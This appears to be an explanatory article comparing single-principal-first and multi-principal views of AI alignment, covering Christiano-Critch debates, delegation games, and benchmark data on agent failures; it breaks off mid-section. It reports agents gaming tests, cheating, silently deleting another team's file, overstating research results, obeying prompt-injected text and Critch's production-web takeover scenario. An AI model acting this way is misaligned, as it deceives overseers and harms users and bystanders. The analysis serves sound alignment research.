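# What single-principal-first and multi-principal views of AI alignment predict about deployment failures, and what the record from 2023 to 2026 shows

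## What are the single-principal-first and multi-principal views of AI alignment?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to get AI systems to act on the goals people intend them to have. Calling a system aligned doesn't specify whom it is aligned with. Alignment researchers use the word "principal" for a party whose instructions or interests an AI system is meant to serve. They borrowed the term from economics, where it means a person or organisation that delegates a task.

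Researchers disagree about what makes AI alignment hard. On the single-principal-first view, the hard part is getting an AI to do what any one principal wants, so that problem should come first. On the multi-principal view, it is serving several parties whose legitimate interests conflict. Few people hold either view in a pure form, and Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, whose writings set out the positions most directly, agree on a good deal.

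An airline's chatbot involves at least four parties. The developer trained the underlying language model. The operator is the airline, which builds a product on that model and gives it standing instructions, such as to offer vouchers before refunds. The user is a traveller with a cancelled flight. A third party is anyone else the conversation affects, such as a fellow passenger whose booking details the traveller asks to see. If the chatbot misreads a date and rebooks the traveller on the wrong day, it fails everyone, but if it talks the traveller out of a refund guaranteed by law, it may be doing exactly what the airline asked.

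### Intent alignment

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives the definition that the single-principal view uses. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This property is usually called intent alignment. The operator is whoever the AI works for, and the definition doesn't specify who that is, so H could be the airline or the traveller.

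The important word in Christiano's definition is "trying". He compares the AI to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for H. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, or miss a bad side effect, and still count as aligned. For example, if A goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H really prefers oranges, Christiano calls the behaviour aligned because A is trying to do what H wants. Teaching the assistant more about H would make it a better assistant without making it any more aligned. He keeps the definition narrow because a broader one would include subproblems that he considers much less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques.

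This makes the definition hard to check against real products. A wrong rebooking looks the same in the log whether the chatbot tried to get it right and failed or was pursuing something else, such as a short conversation. Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise" and that it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system. He also warns against inferring the motive from the training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that humans are trying to maximise it.

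### One human or many, one AI or many

Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, organise their research agenda around delegation. They find it considerably less clear what "aligned" should mean once there are several stakeholders. Their grid counts the humans first and the AI systems second. Applied to the airline, it looks like this:

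| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | Single/single: the airline plans its own timetable with one model | Single/multi: the airline runs separate agents for pricing, crews and maintenance |
| **Several human stakeholders** | Multi/single: the airline and the traveller both rely on one chatbot | Multi/multi: the traveller's own booking agent haggles with the airline's chatbot |

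An institution can count as one stakeholder if it is unified enough for an AI system to model it as a single human. Critch and Krueger leave open the research question of when an institution is that unified. An airline whose lawyers want refunds paid and whose sales staff want them avoided is arguably two principals.

Much of the safety research up to 2020 studied single/single delegation, in which one party delegates to one AI system. Critch and Krueger think researchers focused on this case because it is easier to think about, and because making an AI do what even one person wants was still a challenge in many domains. They worry that the arrangement is unstable. Their multiplicity thesis is that soon after one party learns to delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and the creators or their rivals will have reasons to copy the system. A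 breakthrough in single/single delegation could then do damage, because companies would release many systems for many customers before anyone understood how those systems interact.

### The case for starting with one principal

Even a perfect rule for weighing a traveller's refund against an airline's costs has no effect in a system that does not try to follow its instructions. Critch and Krueger themselves accept this. They call alignment with a single human the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI into society, and they think cases with many parties are highly unlikely to go well without it.

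Defenders of the single-principal-first view also argue that aligning an AI with a group requires everything needed to align it with one person, plus a further step. If aligning it with one person is much harder than the further step, then even someone who cares only about groups should put most of their effort into the one-person problem. This argument does not depend on the belief that one person's wishes should rule everyone else. Its defenders think the further step is small partly because people already use contracts, firms and elections to settle conflicts, and AI systems could sign, vote and negotiate within them. An aligned AI could also help design better arrangements.

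*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists two assumptions common in the field: an AI with one human principal should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and an AI with several should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) traces a well-known problem with aggregation to Condorcet in 1785. Suppose three voters rank three options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no option beats both of the others. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that, given a few mild conditions, the only rule certain to avoid problems of this kind is dictatorship.

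Korinek and Balwit do not consider the task hopeless, because an AI can respect the rankings a society agrees on even when others remain unsettled. For example, a society may agree that A is better than both B and C but never agree how to rank B against C. This is a reasonable answer for easy cases, but a voucher-or-refund dispute may well be one of the unsettled ones.

### Who pays for which part

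Critch's case for the multi-principal view rests more on financial incentives than on theorems. Firms make money by making AI serve their customers, so they will fund that work whether or not safety researchers contribute. Work to prevent harm to other people has no comparable source of funding.

Critch's 2020 essay *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* does contain this argument, worked out field by field. Robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in changed conditions, has never lacked attention because technology companies need it to roll out products. Preference learning, the study of how machines can model what people want, has always been crucial to advertising. Critch scores ten fields out of ten for how much they help with existential safety (preventing catastrophes on the scale of human extinction) and for how neglected they are, including a forecast for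 2030. He calls the scores "entirely subjective". Seven of the ten are enough to show the pattern:

| Field | Setting | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Zero/single | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability (making a model's reasoning legible) | Single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
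| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch's scores fit the argument only roughly. Preference learning drops to zero and accountability stays at five, as the argument suggests they should. But side-effect minimisation, a single/single field, ends with the same score as computational social choice, and fairness ends as crowded as interpretability. Even by Critch's own scores, the number of people involved is a poor guide to whether a field will find support.

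Critch narrows the claim further when he discusses externalities, which are costs that fall on people who never agreed to them. He expects companies to handle externalities for which one party is responsible, at least well enough to sell a legal product, because these are easier to define and punish under the law. He expects multilateral externalities, which several interacting parties produce together, to persist. For example, the law can deal with a chatbot that leaks one passenger's booking much more easily than with ten airlines' pricing agents that jointly push up fares. According to the show notes for the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he considers externalities among competing AI systems and their stakeholders the most likely source of existential risk. His argument therefore allows for some harms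 to others being fixed, which matters when testing it against lawsuits.

Critch also holds that alignment research leads companies to deploy powerful systems sooner. He makes the same complaint about robustness research, and a critic answered that the effect depends on how firms decide when to ship. If a firm ships a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, better research changes the date, but the product is no more reliable than before. If the firm instead ships once the sum of reliability and speed reaches a threshold, progress on reliability yields slower, more reliable products. Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that he treats it as roughly the only factor. That is an empirical claim about firms, and much of his position depends on it.

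### The production web

In 2021 Critch published a fictional scenario, the "production web", about companies that hand their management to AI. The most automated companies act faster and outcompete the rest. They trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction and utilities, until the web can run without outside input. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving or merely appeasing humanity. Eventually industry uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

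Christiano objected that this was a plain case of single-principal misalignment. He asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine in the firm had it, and why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. Critch answered that the board had already told the AI to stop checking in, because check-ins made the company slow and slow companies lost. Every board wanted the others to stop doing this, but none could get the rest to agree. Critch therefore saw the failure as one of principals not reaching an agreement, since the AI had followed its orders. Christiano still thought that a system that keeps its principal happy with each decision while drifting away from what that principal really wants is a central example of the problem alignment research is meant to solve.

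The disagreement was partly about the meaning of "alignment". Critch treats alignment as a quantity and argued that small misalignments, repeated often enough, overwhelm everything else. He pointed out that 0.9999 raised to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees but maintained that the story is risky precisely to the extent that its AI systems are misaligned. He agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining.

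Another participant suggested a more practical crux, which is how much human effort a check-in takes. In this view, if a small team can do one in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned to begin with and competition caused the rest of the problem. Christiano's description fits better if a check-in takes a large fraction of the human effort that went into training the system.

Christiano's reading of the story as written seems stronger, since a firm is not serving its shareholders if they run out of oxygen. But a milder version of Critch's point still holds, because a board can knowingly give an order it wishes it did not have to give, and an AI that carries it out has not disobeyed anyone.

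### Whose goals count

Korinek and Balwit distinguish between direct and social alignment, which helps to sort such cases. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects other people. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. Korinek and Balwit read Christiano's definition as largely a definition of direct alignment.

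In Korinek and Balwit's examples, the same harm can be a failure of direct or social alignment, depending on what the operator wanted. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves out race to avoid bias. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and discriminates anyway. The people harmed are job applicants, yet Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of direct alignment, because Ted was trying to prevent it. Mark builds a recommendation model that increases both engagement and political polarisation on a social network. If he learns of the polarisation and carries on, the failure is social. In another version, the model and the harm are the same but the polarisation dismays him, and the failure is direct.

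This is harder to apply to a deployed assistant, which can involve several parties. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and they note that different entities could fill these roles. In the airline's case they do, and the traveller giving the chatbot instructions is yet another party. LaCroix (2026) addresses this in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* by treating alignment as relative to a principal, so a system can be well aligned for one party and misaligned for another.

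On this account, misalignment can arise along three axes: the objectives may capture the principal's goal badly, the principal may lack information about the system, or the principals may conflict with one another. Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another. LaCroix calls the people who build, deploy, profit from or use a system its shareholders, and the people it affects its stakeholders. LaCroix expects the most consequential failures where the two groups are distinct.

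LaCroix also comes closest to publishing a forecast. The paper's "scaling hypothesis" is that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, more widely deployed and answerable to more varied people. The contrasting easy case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, which has a narrow target and few direct stakeholders. Under the hypothesis, alignment gets harder because humans know less about what the system is doing and because the principals disagree more. A rise in failures of either kind would therefore fit the hypothesis, so it is little use for choosing between the two views.

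Neither camp published a list of predictions about chatbots and agents. The figures they offered concern the fate of humanity. In Daniel Filan's December 2021 interview, Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. In the 2021 exchange, Critch gave at least a 10 percent chance that cultures would race to give up control of their technology and that this would end in human extinction this century. He named one observation that would move him towards alignment work: large technology companies no longer trying to make their systems do what the companies want. He did not expect to see it. Predictions about which failures should shrink in deployed products, and who should complain, therefore have to be derived from each view's premises.

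## What does each view predict about failures in deployed AI?

Most failures can be sorted by one test, which doesn't assume that either view is right: would the harm still have happened if the AI had done exactly what the party instructing it wanted? If not, it was a failure toward the instruction-giver. If so, it was a conflict failure, in which the AI does what one party wants and wrongs another party with a legitimate claim.

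By this rule, the airline's chatbot fails the people instructing it when it rebooks the traveller for the wrong day. If it follows the airline's orders to talk the traveller out of a refund, that is a conflict failure.

A party's instructions can differ from what it wanted. Suppose the airline writes "never discuss refunds" because it doesn't want the chatbot to promise specific amounts, and the chatbot then tells travellers that no refund exists. The chatbot took the instruction literally and produced a result the airline did not want, so this is still a failure toward the instruction-giver. According to Korinek and Balwit, such a failure can begin when the principal works out its goals, when it conveys them to the system, or when the system turns them into actions. The rule covers all three steps, but it is hard to apply when a principal never decided what it wanted in a particular case,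 because there is then no wish to compare the outcome with.

Who is harmed doesn't determine which class a failure belongs to. A traveller might lose the same refund because the airline's chatbot misread the fare rules, which is a failure toward the instruction-giver, or because the airline told it to steer people towards vouchers, which is a conflict failure. Ted's résumé screener harmed job applicants, but this was a failure toward Ted, the instruction-giver.

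A failure's class can also change over time. If Mark would have minded the polarisation, his recommendation model was failing him until he found out. Once he knew and kept using the model anyway, the same harm became a conflict failure. To sort real cases, it therefore helps to know what the operator wrote in the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), when it learned of the harm, and what it did next.

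Some harms belong partly to each class. LaCroix discusses predictive policing, in which a model trained on past arrests suggests where officers should patrol. Arrest records track police activity better than crime, so the model sends officers back to neighbourhoods they already over-police. If the police only wanted less crime, a model that served that goal would remove much of the harm to residents. Some harm might remain, because heavy patrols are a burden even where crime is high. Anyone tallying such cases has to split them between the classes or count them twice.

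Failures toward the instruction-giver also need to be divided into competence failures, where the AI tried and could not do the task, and intent failures, where it pursued something else. One way to tell them apart is to remove the shortcut the system took and see whether it can do the task. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug and instead edits the test so that the broken code passes. If the agent fixes the bug after someone locks the test file, it already had the ability, and the original failure looks like one of intent. If it still can't fix the bug, the case is less clear, since an agent may cheat because the task is too hard for it.

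### Authority failures

The sorting rule assumes that everyone knows who is instructing the AI, but some failures happen because the AI gets this wrong. In a prompt injection, a model wrongly treats text in a page, file or tool result as an instruction. For example, a traveller's assistant might open a web page containing hidden text that tells it to send the traveller's passport number to a stranger, and do so. Under the sorting rule, the harm disappears if the traveller counts as the instructing party, but remains if whoever wrote the hidden text does.

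Such cases need a third class, authority failures, in which the AI obeys a source that had no right to instruct it or ranks two sources in the wrong order. It makes sense to check for these failures before applying the rule. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, draws a related distinction between corrigible agents, which accept correction from legitimate principals, and submissive agents, which follow any instruction, including a malicious one.

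All three classes of failure can occur in one phone call. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes commercial agents that negotiate bills and cancel subscriptions for a customer. The company's representative may flatter the agent, press it or invent a deadline to get information or concessions that the customer never approved. If the agent gives in and reads out the customer's bank balance, it has treated an opponent as a principal, which is an authority failure. If it doesn't ask for the discount, it has failed the customer. If it wins the discount with a lie that the customer wanted it to tell, it has harmed the company, which is a conflict failure.

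These are hard to measure separately. According to *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, existing agent benchmarks treat the principal and the person the agent is talking to as one "user", and helpfulness benchmarks count helping the other side as a success.

An authority failure also requires a correct ranking that the system got wrong. Nearly everyone agrees that a stranger's web page should rank below the traveller, but there is no such agreement on whether the airline's voucher policy should rank above the traveller's interest in a refund. A chatbot that follows the policy hasn't clearly misranked anyone, so that case remains a conflict failure.

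Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sorts risks differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has four categories:

| DeepMind's category | What happens | Nearest class under the sorting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | Competence failure |
| Misalignment | The AI does something it knows the developer didn't intend | Intent failure |
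| Misuse | The user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | Conflict failure, with the user giving the orders |
| Structural risks | Several agents interact and no single one is at fault | Often a conflict failure with many parties |

This scheme helps developers decide what to work on. It is less useful for comparing the two views because it measures both misuse and misalignment against the developer's intent. A harm that the developer or operator wants, such as the lost refund, doesn't clearly fit the scheme unless it counts as structural.

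### Delegation games

The two views would disagree about very little if work on one class of failure automatically reduced the others. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a relevant mathematical model, in which several principals each hand their decisions to their own AI agent and the agents then interact. A control failure occurs when an agent doesn't act in line with its principal's preferences. A cooperation failure occurs when the agents work badly together, which can happen even if each serves its own principal.

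In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the Autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both choose the same road, congestion costs each car 3 points on the Autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The scores, with car 1's first, are:

| | Car 2 takes the Autobahn | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
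| **Car 1 takes the beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If each car has the same preferences as its passenger, there is no control failure. Each car still does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, scoring 3 instead of 2 if the other takes the Autobahn and 6 instead of 0 if the other takes the beachfront. Both therefore take the Autobahn. Each car acts on its own passenger's preferences, but the passengers average 3 points, when they would have averaged 4 if one car had taken the beachfront.

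Sourbut and colleagues then split both control and cooperation into alignment and capability. This gives four measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | How similar are the agent's preferences to its principal's? | How much of what it could attain, given the others' choices, does the agent attain? |
| **Cooperation** | How similar are the agents' preferences to one another? | How far do the agents overcome the losses that selfish play would cause? |

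The alignment score compares an agent's preferences with its principal's on a common scale, because multiplying all of someone's scores by ten doesn't change what that person prefers. The score is 1 minus half the distance between the two sets of preferences, so identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. The capability score for control is 0.8 if an agent got 8 points when it could have got anything from 0 to 10, given what the others did.

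The most relevant result from Sourbut and colleagues is that the four measures are independent. They prove that, in some game, any three can keep their values while the fourth takes any value. They also prove that control can be perfect while almost all welfare is lost.

In an invented example, two customers each have an agent that tries to book scarce tickets, and each agent can either send requests at a polite rate or flood the server. If both are polite, each customer gets a payoff of 0.99. If only one floods, its customer gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both flood, the server nearly collapses and each customer gets 0.01. Each agent does better for its own customer by flooding, whether the other agent is polite (1 instead of 0.99) or floods (0.01 instead of 0). Both agents therefore flood, and each customer gets 0.01 instead of 0.99, even though both agents are perfectly obedient and competent.

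The model also gives an upper limit on how much the principals can lose compared with their best achievable outcome. In simplified form:

loss ≤ misalignment between agents and principals + agents' individual errors + failure to cooperate + a remainder

Aligning each agent with its own principal reduces only the misalignment term directly. The remainder depends partly on how similar the agents' preferences are and how much weight each principal gets in the agents' bargain. Even when the agents are perfectly capable, cooperate perfectly and each shares its own principal's preferences, the model guarantees only that no principal could do better without another doing worse, so one principal could still get nearly everything.

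One result supports the single-principal-first view. In some games, tiny errors by individual agents destroy almost all of the group's welfare, so some harms that look like conflicts of interest would disappear if the agents were more competent.

The model doesn't fit every deployed product, because it gives each principal a separate agent. It can't represent an airline and a traveller who share one chatbot, or a bystander who has no agent. Its independence result shows which outcomes are possible but doesn't measure how likely they are. LaCroix similarly warns that the three axes of misalignment affect each other in real systems, even though one can analyse them separately. The mathematics therefore rules out the claim that control guarantees good outcomes for everyone, but it doesn't show which failures will decrease.

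### Three pairs of predictions

Both views imply that competence failures should become rarer on any given task, because developers have strong reasons to improve ability. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that Christiano's overview *AI alignment landscape* (2019) applies an "alignment tax", the extra technical burden of safety, to alignment but not to competence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise says that standard engineering practices such as testing should drastically reduce mistakes.

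The single-principal-first view predicts that intent failures will persist or change form as models become more capable, because it treats trying and succeeding as separate problems. In the talk *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) argued that competence may improve with time while alignment remains a separate challenge. A more capable model may even get better at reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, crude tricks that anyone can spot could give way to subtle ones that pass review.

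The multi-principal view predicts that conflict failures will persist or grow even when AI systems obey, because a more capable obedient tool is more useful to fraudsters as well as to honest customers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that people can carry out a harmful plan with an AI only if it reliably acts on their goals, so success at alignment raises the risk of misuse. They are writing about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI better than humans at virtually all intellectual work, but they think a milder version of the trade-off may exist for current systems.

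This argument has a gap, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung partly acknowledge when they say that some approaches to alignment need not increase misuse, at least in principle. A model that serves a developer who forbids fraud can refuse to help a user commit fraud, and a more capable model may be better at recognising it. The prediction seems more secure when the developer or operator wants the harm, because then no one higher up has told the model to refuse.

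The second pair of predictions concerns complaints. If the main difficulty is getting AI to do what its principal wants, most complaints should come from people the AI let down, such as a business whose agent deleted its files or a user who relied on a false answer. If the main difficulty is conflict, most should come from people the AI was used or built against, such as someone whose face appears in a fake video. Which view a complaint supports depends on what it alleges, not just on who makes it. A customer who says that a chatbot malfunctioned supports the first view, while a customer who says that it worked as the company intended supports the second.

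Complaints are also a biased sample of failures. A disappointed user can cancel a subscription, but the person in the fake video may have no remedy except a complaint or a lawsuit. Third parties would probably be prominent in court even if they suffered a minority of the harm. A lack of complaints isn't good evidence of success either. One commenter on Critch's 2020 essay doubted that passing internal review and not immediately triggering lawsuits showed that a product was well enough aligned.

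The third pair of predictions concerns fixes, particularly the instruction hierarchy, a trained order of priority among instruction sources (usually system, developer, user, then tool output). Both views imply that training a model on such a ranking should work where people agree on the ranking. They disagree about how much this would reduce failures in deployed products.

On the single-principal-first view, better alignment to a single principal should prevent many deployment failures, because a large part of the problem was that models didn't reliably follow the right instructions. Shah made a similar argument in reply to Critch. He said most public demands on AI will ask developers to give their systems some property, such as fairness. Developers can then work out which behaviour has that property, train for it and check that it holds in new situations. He expected this to work within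 a decade for demands such as requiring that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

The multi-principal view predicts that failures will remain wherever the ranking is in dispute or someone has no rank. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different people, explains why. Agents that answer to one principal can refer any conflict to that principal, but when Alice's agent and Bob's agent disagree, nobody has the authority to decide. Even if a developer ranks Alice first and the model follows that ranking perfectly, Bob has no reason to accept the result. The fellow passenger whose booking details the traveller wants to see is an example of someone with no rank.

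| | Both views | Single-principal-first view | Multi-principal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As models become more capable** | Competence failures shrink | Intent failures persist or change form | Conflict failures persist or grow |
| **Who complains and sues** | Some people of both kinds | Mainly people the AI let down | Mainly people the AI was used or built against |
| **After training on a ranking of instructions** | Models follow the ranking where people agree on it | Failures in real use fall substantially | Failures remain where the ranking is in dispute or a party has no rank |

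The predictions "persist or change form" and "persist or grow" are hard to refute, because almost any continued trouble satisfies them. They are more useful as claims about how fast some failures decline relative to others. It would count against the single-principal-first view if intent failures fell as fast as competence failures without special effort. Evidence that conflict failures fall as fast as failures toward the instruction-giver would count against the multi-principal view.

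### Strong and weak versions

How much the evidence can show also depends on which version of each view is being tested. The strong single-principal-first view is that once AI reliably does what each principal wants, existing institutions can handle most of the remaining problems. This implies that conflict failures should decline without much dedicated technical work. The weak version is only that the one-principal problem should be solved first. It is compatible with any number of conflict failures in 2026, because they can be left for later.

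In the strong version of the multi-principal view, companies will solve the one-principal problem for commercial reasons, but solving it does little for everyone else or makes things worse. In the weak version, both problems are serious and conflict between principals gets too little attention.

The weak versions of the two views are compatible, and people on both sides often sound closer to these than to the strong versions. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gave a chance of around 35 percent that humanity loses control of an early general AI and goes extinct, and a further 50 percent that it goes extinct through a gradual handover of the economy to machines. He was glad that people were working on what he calls the obedience problem, because that work addresses much of the loss-of-control risk. But he didn't think obedience would stop the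 handover, since some people giving the orders would be indifferent to human survival.

In a comment on Critch's 2020 essay, Vanessa Kosoy split the disagreement into questions that evidence could help answer. She distinguished progress in capability, in aligning one AI with one user, and in aligning all AI systems with society. What to work on then depends on how fast each would advance by default, how hard each is, and whether one must come before another. Data from deployed products provide some evidence about the default speeds, but much less about how hard the problems will be for far more powerful systems.

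Christiano has questioned whether such products are the right place to look. He worried that companies would use alignment techniques to make models extremely inoffensive, and that people annoyed by those models would turn against alignment. Stephen Casper shared the worry but rejected the general idea that work on existential safety is separate from near-term applications. Casper's position seems more reasonable here, because a theory about why AI fails should have some bearing on how it fails now. Still, a chatbot's record is weak evidence about how an AI that runs a company would fail.

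### Rates, counts and shares

Even with the failures sorted, the same data can seem to support opposite conclusions. The numbers below are invented. Suppose that an AI product becomes more reliable from one year to the next while its use grows from 10 million to 100 million tasks.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 100 million |
| Failures toward the instruction-giver, per million tasks | 100 | 20 |
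| Conflict failures, per million tasks | 50 | 40 |
| Failures toward the instruction-giver, total | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Conflict failures, total | 500 | 4,000 |
| Conflict failures as a share of the total | 33% | 67% |

The developer can truthfully say that the product became safer by both rates, and a regulator can truthfully say that it harmed more people, because both counts rose. The conflict share doubled because the rate of conflict failures fell by only a fifth, while the rate of failures toward the instruction-giver fell by four fifths.

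The predictions about capability concern failure rates, ideally compared on the same kinds of task, since people give harder jobs to better models. Complaints and lawsuits depend more on the number of failures. A rise in lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that models are getting worse unless one also knows how much people use them, and public lists of incidents rarely include usage figures.

Shares avoid this problem because growth in use cancels out when both classes of failure come from the same set of tasks. But shares depend on which failures get reported. If the public heard of half the failures toward the instruction-giver but only a quarter of the conflict failures, the visible conflict share in the invented example would rise from 20 to 50 percent. The direction is right, but the level is too low in both years. If journalists' interest in conflict failures grew between the two years,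 the direction could be wrong too.

Totals can also hide the intent failures that the single-principal-first view predicts. Suppose that 90 of the original 100 failures toward the instruction-giver per million tasks were competence failures and 10 were intent failures, and that the later 20 were 5 competence failures and 15 intent failures. The total fell by 80 percent, but intent failures rose by half. A falling total is therefore not evidence against that view unless someone counts the two kinds of failure separately.

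### Likelihood ratios

An observation that fits one view very well is no reason to prefer that view if it fits the other equally well. The strength of the evidence is given by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation on one view divided by its probability on the other. Multiplying the prior odds between the views by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose someone gives the two views even odds and then sees something that had a probability of 0.8 on the multi-principal view and 0.6 on the single-principal-first view. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, so the odds move only from 50:50 to 57:43. If the probability on the single-principal-first view had been 0.2, the ratio would have been 4 and the odds would have moved to 80:20. The probability on the multi-principal view is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how unlikely the observation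 was on the single-principal-first view.

Both views confidently predict a fall in competence failures, so observing one has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and gives almost no help in choosing between them. The ratio also depends on which version of the single-principal-first view is being compared. A steady stream of conflict failures might have a probability of 0.3 on the strong version and 0.7 on the weak one, which makes no claim about them. If the probability on the multi-principal view is 0.8, the ratio is 2.7 against the strong version and only 1.1 against the weak one.

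These probabilities are judgements, and anyone who assigns them in 2026 already knows much of what happened. They can easily misremember a favourite view as having predicted it. They can also count the same evidence more than once. Three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would move even odds to about 70:30, but three news reports about one lawsuit are a single observation.

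## Do AI systems let down the people instructing them less as they become more capable?

AI agents fail at paid work less often than they did a year ago. The clearest figures come from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 240 projects that human freelancers had already completed for money, in fields such as animation, architecture and game development. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to hand in finished work. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

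Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3 percent at its high-effort setting thirteen months later. Three other recent models in the same comparison scored between 17.9 and 21.3 percent. Both years' scores come from the same benchmark, which avoids the usual problem that people give harder jobs to better models.

The improvement looks larger when one counts successes than when one counts failures. Successes became more than 16 times as common, while failures fell by two fifths, from 97.5 to 58.7 percent of projects. A client who gives Fable 5.2 a project of this kind will more often than not get worse work than a freelancer would have delivered.

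The score also doesn't separate competence failures from intent failures. If an agent hands in half an animation, the project counts as failed whether the agent couldn't finish it or stopped early and presented it as complete. Most of the improvement is probably in competence, because the projects need skills that agents in 2025 often lacked.

Progress has been slower where results are hard to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most of the evidence that agents can do research comes from narrow tasks with verifiable answers.

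Suppose an agent is asked to invent a new way of training AI models, falls well short and reports success. Missing the target is a competence failure, but the overstatement is harder to classify. The agent may have misjudged its own data, as hopeful human researchers do, or its training may have rewarded confident reports. Either way, the false report makes the failure worse for someone who can't check the work.

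### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking is easier to count than overstatement, because testers can build a task with a tempting shortcut and see which models take it. Gray Swan, an AI security company, did this for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

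Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, a user wants more free space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
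|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Newer models from the same developer cheat less. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model that Gray Swan tested had a cheating rate below 20 percent, far lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash's. We would expect this if agents cheat mainly because they can't do the task honestly. But a new model usually comes with new training as well as more ability, so we can't tell from the trend within a company which of the two explains the drop.

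Claude Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index as Claude Opus 5.5, yet the two models cheat at the same rate. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually trail the best closed models in ability. But the four that Gray Swan tested cheated at rates between 16.6 and 44.1 percent, all lower than the rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences in training therefore seem to explain more of the variation in cheating than differences in ability.

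That inference is uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could differ from Fable 5.2's even though their measured rates are tied. A proper test would train one base model in two ways and run both versions through the same scenarios.

### Cheating because nobody said not to

Some cheating may be closer to misunderstanding than to disobedience. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested this with 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. In each task the model had to find a "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves it broke into a system. Every model attempted every task under three sets of instructions, and Kouremetis had all 1,518 runs audited individually.

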